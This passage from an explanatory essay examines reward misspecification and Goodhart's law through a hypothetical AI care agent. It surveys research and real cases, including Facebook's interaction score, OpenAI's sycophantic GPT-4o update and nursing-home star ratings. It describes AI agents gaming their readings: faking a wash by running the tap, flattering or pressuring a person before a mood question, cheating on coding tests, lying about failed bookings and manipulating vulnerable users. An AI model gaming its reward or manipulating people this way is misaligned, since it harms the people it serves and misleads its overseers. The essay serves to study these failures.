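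Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that optimising a proxy does harm when the floors are not low. In the example, an agent that starts at (2, 2) and ignores beauty still raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true value that has a worst possible level. If nothing could be worse than −5, every state would be better than −6, and the set of possible states above −6 would extend downwards without limit. Yet a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

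The second objection matters for the care example because there is probably a limit to how bad one person's day can be. The more realistic danger is that autonomy falls to its floor, so that the person might never leave the house or make a decision. Neth proposes a condition called Balance, based on the idea that the unmentioned attributes are not all at their floors in the best possible states. If so, Theorem 1 implies that the agent's final state is not among the best, but not that the person ends up worse off than at the start.

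An omission can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x lets the agent produce another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the state that maximises the proxy also maximises the true value.

### Agents that partly share the true aims

The agents in these examples pursue the proxy and nothing else. An agent may also have learned something about what people want, perhaps from examples of human behaviour. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this in a model with five axioms:

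1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Effort is limited.
5. Tools that work together create new dimensions of quality, beyond those of each tool alone.

The main result needs only the first four. A number λ between 0 and 1 states how far the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the true aims it has absorbed. If dimension i has true weight wᵢ and reward weight rᵢ, the agent behaves as if its weight were

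λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

The distortion index, Dᵢ, is this effective weight divided by wᵢ. The agent allocates its effort across the dimensions to maximise the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its effective weight, and effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

Under Proposition 1, no unmeasured dimension gets more effort than it would under the true weights, and each gets less if every dimension receives some effort in both cases. The total true value falls short of the best possible. The proof relies on the unmeasured dimensions having the lowest index, 1 − λ. If one of them got at least its ideal effort, every dimension with a higher index would get more than its ideal effort, and total effort would exceed what the agent has.

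Suppose the person's true weights are 0.3 for health, 0.3 for mood, 0.1 for contact, 0.1 for hygiene and 0.2 for autonomy, the reward is R, and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that output is the square root of effort, so each item's share of effort is proportional to the square of its effective weight. Autonomy should then get about 17 per cent of the agent's effort, but it gets about 4 per cent. An agent that pursued only R would have λ = 1 and give autonomy no effort. Proposition 1 compares the agent's choice with the ideal one, so it doesn't imply that the person would be better off without the agent.

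Wang and Huang also claim, in Corollary 1(b), that a measured dimension gets more than its ideal effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight, or equivalently whenever its index is above 1. This is false. A counterexample uses the same λ of 0.5 and square-root outputs, with three dimensions that each have a true weight of 1.

| Dimension | Reward weight | Index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
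|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5.5 | 33% | 95% |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% | 4% |
| Third | Unmeasured | 0.5 | 33% | 1% |

The second dimension loses nearly all its effort even though its reward weight is above its true weight. The corollary's proof shows that effort on a dimension rises with that dimension's effective weight when the value of effort elsewhere stays the same. But the large reward on the first dimension raises the value of effort there, which draws effort away from the other two.

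Whether a dimension gets more than its ideal share depends only on its index relative to the others. In this example, the index must exceed the square root of the average squared index, which is about 3.25. The matching claim about low weights, Corollary 1(c), fails for the same reason. If the first two reward weights were both 0.8, both indices would be 0.9, yet each of those dimensions would get 43 per cent of the effort. Proposition 1 still holds because it relies only on unmeasured dimensions having the lowest index.

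Wang and Huang suggest computing the indices before deployment to find which dimensions are at risk. This could still be useful if designers compared the indices with one another. A designer who compared each index with 1 would have judged the second dimension safe.

### Adding the missing component

A designer who notices an omission can add it to the score, which works quite well in the website example. If the agent optimises an equal sum of one, two, three or all four attributes, the true value ends at 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20 respectively. With three attributes, the site ends up better than its starting value of 16, but the fourth attribute still falls to zero. By Theorem 2, a single omission is enough for unlimited loss if the floor is low enough and the compactness condition holds.

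The new component also has to measure the missing good accurately. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it. If the designer adds a daily question about dignity and the person always answers politely, the agent has little more reason to protect dignity than before, and the weights on the other components are still too high.

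A reward can fail even when it includes every attribute people care about, if it trades them off wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute but have this flaw. They prove that when the possible attribute levels are bounded, some such proxy leads to the worst point on the Pareto front. In their example, a restaurant agent has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its reward rises with both. The agent may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

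On the website, the worst points on the front have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, which is no better than rewarding a single attribute. But Cross and colleagues prove only that a proxy this bad exists, and they say they can't tell how likely training is to produce one. Moderately wrong weights do far less damage here. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when they should be equal, the site ends at about (7.3, 5.5, 3.7, 1.8). Its true value is then 18.3, which is better than the 17.3 it reaches with correct weights on only three attributes.

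Wang and Huang doubt that designers can keep up with evaluation as agents gain tools. If a care agent can both lock doors and order medicine, for example, someone has to check that the delivery can get in, which neither tool would require alone. If every pair of tools interacts, five tools give at least 15 dimensions of quality and twenty tools give at least 210. A designer who can make only two checks per tool would cover at most 67 per cent of the dimensions with five tools and 19 per cent with twenty. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This count weights all dimensions equally, though, and many of the interactions may hardly matter to the person.

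Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once it is found, but they worry that a very capable agent could fail in too many ways for anyone to list in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe fixed reward based on outcomes must contain an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The designer can't know which good outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to identify a great many alternatives.

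Marklund and colleagues' basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are more regular, since someone who would hate to be locked in the bedroom would also hate to be locked in the kitchen. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the amount of information required could still be prohibitive. They also prove that even a reward containing little information can improve on an uninformed policy if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. In the website example, the true value similarly rose for the first half of the path.

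Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider updating the proxy as the world changes. They also consider forbidding the agent to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out, which requires no new component. If diversity and community had to stay at 6, the agent would stop at the second row of the table, with a true value of 19.5 out of a possible 20. Every gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. But the agent would have to leave unchanged many things that nobody had listed.

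## How can an agent raise each reading without helping the person?

Even if a designer added components for autonomy, privacy and everything else of value, the function would still reward readings, and Goodhart's law would apply to each reading. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### The four variants

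Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. If each reading is the true value plus a random error, picking the highest reading favours actions that had lucky errors as well as actions that did good. Suppose the agent tries 30 daily routines for one day each and keeps the one with the highest mood reading. The true moods average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors have the same standard deviation, and both follow a bell curve. The winning routine will have a reading of about 0.64, but on average half of its lead over the 0.5 average is luck, so the true mood is about 0.57.

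In general, the expected true lead is the observed lead multiplied by

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because an agent can use statistics to discount the luck. Trying each routine for ten days would cut the share of luck in this example from a half to about 9 per cent. The person is still better off with the lucky winner than with an average routine.

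In extremal Goodhart, the agent pushes a reading beyond the range in which it tracked the good. Suppose t hours of conversation do t − t²/4 units of good. The benefit is 0.44 after half an hour and 0.75 after an hour, so a designer whose records show only short conversations would reasonably reward minutes. But the benefit peaks at two hours and falls to zero at four. If s reaches 1 at 240 minutes, the agent has reason to keep talking for the full four hours. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a form in which the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a conversation runs past bedtime and the person starts to lose sleep.

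In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the chain of causes that links the good to the reading. Washing makes the tap run, and the running tap triggers the bathroom sensor. An agent that controls the tap can open it while the person watches television. If that raises y from 0.8 to 1, R rises by 0.02 even though the person hasn't washed. Past records would not have revealed this weakness, because they came from people who ran the tap in order to wash.

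Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Here the second party is the care agent, which aims to raise R. Just before the evening mood question, it can flatter the person or remark that a low score would worry their daughter. If either raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, R rises by 0.06.

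The boundary between the causal and adversarial variants is blurred. Manheim and Garrabrant call an intervention causal when the regulator makes it, and a "cobra effect" when an agent makes it in response to an incentive. Opening the tap to fake a wash is therefore causal if the care agent counts as the designer's tool, and adversarial if it counts as a separate party. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law was not about regressional effects. Both objections seem fair. A designer can stop the agent from faking a wash by taking away its control of the tap, but it is much harder to stop the agent from pressuring the person.

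### Where a weighted sum sends the effort

The table compares these tricks with an honest walk, using invented but plausible figures.

| Action | Minutes | Change in reading | Gain in R | Gain in R per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walk | 60 | h + 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Chatter | 60 | s + 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.0008 |
| Running the tap | 1 | y + 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Flattery before the mood question | 1 | m + 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

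Hygiene is the easiest reading to fake, since the agent needs nobody's cooperation. Faking the mood reading takes about as little time and adds three times as much to the reward, because mood has a larger weight. A given rise in m increases the weighted sum by the same amount, whatever caused it.

These two tricks take only two minutes and leave plenty of time for care, but they do greater damage to what the agent learns. If stronger flattery can bring m to 1 every evening, a happier day can no longer raise R, and the agent has no incentive to provide one.

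An agent has more reason to use tricks when honest gains are scarce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small language models that could earn reward either by solving problems or by cheating. After a period of honest work, both went back to cheating. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could count at each training step, and the honest period became shorter as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10. On easier problems, one of the models never went back to cheating.

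In *Countdown-Code* (2026), four models also began to cheat when their true reward levelled off or fell. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. If the same holds for care, the people most at risk are those whose health no routine can improve, because the agent can get little reward from helping them without cheating.

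### Why mood is a special case

The agent can raise the mood reading by influencing the person who gives it, whereas nothing the agent says changes how a wearable measures. The person may feel no better but give a high score to stop the agent pestering them. The agent can also improve their mood for just the ten minutes around the question. Over months, it can lower what the person expects, so that someone who no longer hopes for visitors rates an empty day as a good one.

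*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that attempts to align AI with human goals usually treat those goals as stable, settled in advance and independent of the AI. It argues that none of these assumptions holds when someone has a lasting relationship with an AI system, because the person and the system influence each other.

Good carers cheer people up, so influencing how someone feels isn't wrong in itself. Even a hedonist, who counts ten minutes of pleasure as a real benefit, would object if the agent got a whole day's credit for it. A hedonist would find it harder to criticise an agent for lowering someone's expectations, because the person does feel content. A desire theorist could reply that the person would still want visitors if they thought any would come.

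The agent's influence also makes the mood scores harder to check. A designer who suspected they were wrong would probably ask the person whether the care was good, but the agent may have influenced that answer too.

An agent built on a language model may already flatter users before it is trained on R. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models sided with the user in 48 per cent of moral conflicts, whichever side the user took. The evidence on where this comes from is mixed. One study found flattery in models that had not yet been trained on human feedback, but a later check did not reproduce the result in OpenAI's models at the same stage.

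### Comfort without lasting benefit

*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, ICLR 2026 workshop) presents a simulation of a lonely person. Loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. The researchers trained some agents to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term wellbeing. The agents trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state.

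An agent may behave this way because it discounts the future too heavily or because its reward leaves out the harm. Suppose a comforting chat raises mood by 0.1 today and lowers it by 0.01 on every later day. For an agent rewarded for mood with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the later losses add up to 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.19, which is more than the gain, so it avoids the chat. With γ = 0.9 they add up to only 0.09, so it chats. Raising γ fixes the problem for this agent. An agent rewarded for engagement will chat at any γ, as long as the person keeps talking, because its reward doesn't include the lost mood.

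Designers still have a practical reason to reward engagement. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's wellbeing, points out that changes in wellbeing are slow and hard to observe at scale, while engagement gives constant feedback.

An earlier simulation, *Machine Love* (2023), shows how engagement and flourishing can diverge. It evolved artificial worlds to maximise a simulated inhabitant's engagement. Both rose at first. Then the worlds filled up with places that attracted the inhabitant but did little for its need to belong, and flourishing fell.

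Both simulations include, by design, a kind of comfort that attracts people without meeting their needs. The results show that an optimised agent will find such comfort if it is available, but only studies of people can show whether it exists outside the simulations.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet users of these versions were sadder when conversations ended, by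 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health.

An agent trained on early ratings would therefore learn to seek more closeness than people's later ratings support. But the trial did not include such training, because the researchers set the level of warmth themselves.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and in-person meetings rose by 0.18 more. Emotional state did not change significantly, so a mood score such as m could have missed the improvement. If s had counted conversation with an AI, it might have fallen while human contact rose.

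These effects are small and self-reported by participants who knew how long they had gone without AI. Most participants also used ChatGPT for work and information rather than company. A care agent that talks with someone for hours could displace more human contact than this kind of use, or it could help the person see other people more often by arranging contact.

### Training on users' approval

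*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that training can produce manipulation. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on approval from users simulated by language models, in four settings. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users gave especially good or bad ones a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved answers more likely.

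| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and give tips |
| Booking a trip | Good news, although the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks and urge the user on |
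| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, even though the training method could find manipulative strategies only through random variation in the model's answers. Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had judged its models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. The later result shows that a model needs little ability to do this, because training can select manipulative answers that no one planned.

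In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while advising everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

A care agent has an easier task because it serves one person and can learn over months what pleases them. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater.

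The researchers also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. When they let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

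All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if even a few users reward bad answers. It can't show how common such users are, because the simulated ones were designed to behave that way. The same behaviour appeared in models from another family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Does a more capable agent do more harm?

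In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of how reward hacking changes with an agent's ability. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward and measured the true reward separately.

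| Fault in the reward | Example | Cases in which larger networks did worse on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | Average speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a scope | Measuring speed only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to estimate rates reliably, but they are consistent with the earlier result that moderately wrong weights do limited damage when the readings are accurate.

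In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars and slowed the others slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road permanently. This raised the average speed, because most of the traffic no longer had to make room, but it also raised the average journey time. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions and warn that a designer who extrapolates from smaller agents would not predict them.

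In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even in the behaviour of agents that were exploiting the proxy, so a good correlation gave little protection. They also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector did about as well as guessing on at least one task.

Whether some of these results count as harm depends on whose values define the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks protected the patient better against dangerously low blood sugar, and they scored worse only because the true reward measured the cost to a poorer patient. The motorway case needs no such judgement, since the stranded passengers never reached their destination.

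Later work supports the idea of a threshold, but it also shows that more capable models do not always cheat more. In the programming tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated 8 per cent of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families cheated 45 to 50 per cent of the time. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of cases on one version of the benchmark. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older, weaker one.

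*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks and compared their scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Scores dropped on the hidden tests, and the drop was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably remove it. Part of the drop probably reflects a lack of skill, since a weak model may fail to make features work together even when it isn't exploiting the visible tests.

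The results are compatible if ability makes both honest work and cheating easier. A stronger model has less need to cheat on a task it can complete honestly, but on an impossible task its extra ability can only help it cheat. Caring for someone involves both kinds of task, because an agent can organise a better day but can't cure old age.

Designers may also get more warning than Pan and colleagues expected. *SimHack* (2026) uses reference runs to predict, before full training starts, when a model will begin to exploit its reward. Its predictions held up when the researchers changed the model size, learning rate or task order. But the method compares risks between similar training runs and does not reproduce every detail of training.

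### When optimising a proxy helps

Rewarding an imperfect reading often does good at first. When Pan and colleagues trained agents on a misweighted proxy in the game Riverraid, the agents improved on both the proxy and the true reward early on, but further training did harm. With another faulty reward in the same game, larger networks kept improving on both, except for some agents that exploited a bug. A designer could reasonably conclude that a decent proxy and moderate optimisation are better than no agent.

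El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Harm is more likely when the error has a long tail, where huge mistakes are rare but not negligible.

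The search for a daily routine shows how tails and optimisation strength interact. Suppose one routine in 200 contains a trick, such as pressing the person for a high score, that raises the mood reading to 1 but lowers true mood to 0.3. The agent tries some number of routines and keeps the one with the highest reading.

| Routines tried | Chance that at least one contains a trick | Average true mood if no tricks exist | Average true mood with tricks |
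|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 7% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 70 | 30% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Without tricks, the errors are random and more searching always helps, though by less and less. With tricks, a short search still helps on average, but the benefit peaks at around 15 routines and disappears by about 70, which the agent could try in ten weeks. Beyond that, the more routines the agent tries, the worse off the person is likely to be.

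Capping the readings at 1 limits the size of any single error, but the highest readings can still come mainly from tricks. The designer also doesn't know how rare tricks are. If they were ten times rarer, the turning point in the table would come much later.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. Their premise is convincing for a care agent, because its designer can't list every way it might influence a person. But the designer could still detect the turning point once the agent is at work, if someone independent of the agent regularly checked how the person was doing. The checks would show true mood starting to fall while m kept rising, and the designer could stop the training there, though only after some harm.

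## What has happened when real systems were steered by such scores?

Facebook, OpenAI and the US government have each steered a large system by a composite score and later had to change the score. Facebook's score ordered the posts people see, OpenAI's trained a chatbot, and the government's grades nursing homes. None of these systems was a care agent. In all three cases, somebody had evidence from outside the score that it was going wrong. OpenAI acted on that evidence within days of release, while the other two took years.

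### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the stream of posts that users see first, would rank posts that got friends and family talking above news and video. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said this would strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing, and cited research that passive viewing was worse for them than contact with others. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

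Facebook called its new score "meaningful social interactions". Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the point values from an internal note of December 2017.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare of some substance | 30 |

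Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for accepting an invitation but otherwise agree. A comment of about five words or more counted as substantial. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This favoured friends, but the weight on comments was large enough to outweigh it. A stranger's six-word insult could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a friend's like earned 1 even when counted in full.

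The company chose these weights in little more than a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that they cared more about who responded than how. Many cared little about having their posts reshared. Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. To that extent, the weights reflected what kept people posting, which was not necessarily good for them.

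The News Feed then ranked posts by the interactions they were likely to produce, including those of strangers further down a chain of reshares. Publishers and politicians soon noticed which posts did well. In autumn 2018 the head of BuzzFeed, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed list of things white people supposedly say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Publishers and parties were adapting to a score they did not design, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

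Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. When they surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. But the change worked by the company's business measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note from 2019 that recorded a rise.

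Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) traces how slowly Facebook corrected the weight it gave to "angry" reactions. Each was worth five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts attracting anger were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Staff proposed giving each emotion its own weight, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it cut every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that autumn it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to game the ranking because each was worth 15 likes. After anger's weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before.

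One reason for the delay was that Facebook judged repairs to the score by their effect on the score. Early in 2020 it stopped giving health and civic posts extra credit for the comments and further reshares they might get after being reshared. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending this to other posts. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the interaction score). But a repair that stops rewarding some interactions is quite likely to reduce their number.

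Another repair failed because the scores had no upper limit. Facebook halved the score of posts that its software judged harmful. This was enough to move an ordinary post with a score of a few hundred far down the feed, but a few posts scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top even when halved. In the care example, capping each reading at 1 prevents this particular failure.

The weight on anger was probably a small part of the problem. The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) points out that "love" had the same weight and that people used it about 25 times as often. Merrill and Oremus give weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 2 per cent of the points from these three. That figure somewhat understates their influence, because a ranking depends on differences between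 posts and the angry reactions were concentrated on the worst ones. Still, the 30 points for a comment probably raised divisive posts more than the 5 for an angry reaction.

A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The evidence can't refute this, because the political parties were describing their own conduct and had reason to blame the algorithm, and politics was changing for many other reasons. The findings on misinformation and anger also don't measure wellbeing, which was the stated aim of the change. They do show that some weights were wrong in the judgement of Facebook's own staff. The formula also lacked a term for whether people were glad of an exchange.

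### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and was withdrawing it by the following Monday. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

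OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, aiming for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules of behaviour and liked by users. The post-mortem says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of recent data.

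Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to a summed reward can easily reverse a preference together even if none would do so alone. Suppose the old reward scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.08 towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.12 with any one change and by 0.04 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so training makes flattery more common. This happens without any change to the weight on the primary signal, and testing each change separately would not have revealed it.

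Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The user trial was a poor substitute because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers are better.

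The independent evidence came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some of them said it felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it now calls wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

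In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later post-mortem, the company still defended user ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That reasoning supports using thumbs-down ratings more than thumbs-up ones. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

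The most likely failure here is in how the reward signals were weighted against each other, but the evidence for this is OpenAI's early assessment, which is worded with "may" and "likely". OpenAI did not report training the same update without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users make the explanation plausible, since training on approval alone was enough to teach their model to flatter and manipulate. But several things changed at once in April 2025, so these experiments can't show that approval was the main cause.

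### Star ratings for American nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that oversees the main public health insurance programmes, also grades nursing homes. Since December 2008 it has given each home between one and five stars so that residents and their families can compare homes easily. Unlike OpenAI's testers, who could talk to the model, CMS has to rely for much of its evidence on what the homes report about themselves. The rating has three parts, which CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes in detail.

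| Part | What it covers | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Breaches of federal rules, with more points for serious and widespread ones | Unannounced visits by state inspectors |
| Staffing | Nursing hours per resident and staff turnover | Payroll records that the homes submit |
| Quality measures | Fifteen measures, including falls, pressure ulcers and antipsychotic drugs | Homes' own assessments of residents for ten, insurance claims for five |

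CMS starts with a home's inspection stars and adjusts them, rather than combining the three parts in a weighted sum. A five-star staffing rating adds a star and a one-star staffing rating removes one, and the same applies to the rating for quality measures. A home with three inspection stars can therefore reach five overall through data that it largely supplies itself. This gives homes a reason to work on their records as well as their care, and the stars matter to their income. Connole (2026) quotes an industry adviser who says that most homes need at least three stars to be a hospital's preferred partner.

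The staffing part does use a sum, and its components overlap. Of a possible 380 points, up to 100 are for total nursing hours, 100 for hours worked by registered nurses, 50 for nursing hours at weekends and 130 for low turnover. An hour that a registered nurse works on a Saturday counts towards all three measures of hours. CMS may well want registered nurses to count extra, but readers can't tell how much extra from the published maximum points.

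Converting points into stars also gives homes an incentive to focus on crossing the thresholds. A home needs 255 points for four staffing stars and 320 for five. Improving from 260 points to 310 therefore earns it nothing, while moving from 315 to 325 adds a star to its overall rating. Until July 2022, four staffing stars were enough to earn that extra star.

The inspection stars are harder to inflate because CMS grades them on a curve. In each state, the best 10 per cent of homes get five stars and the worst 20 per cent get one. CMS grades within states because inspections vary between them. Under the August 2026 cut-offs in CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 60 penalty points would get one star in Alabama and four in Illinois. Because the percentages are fixed, these stars can't show whether homes in general are getting better or worse.

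The clearest evidence of misreporting concerns antipsychotic drugs. Nursing homes sometimes use these drugs, which can be fatal, to sedate residents who are hard to manage. CMS therefore measures the percentage of long-stay residents who receive them, but excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a standard treatment. A home can lower its percentage by prescribing the drugs less or by recording more schizophrenia diagnoses.

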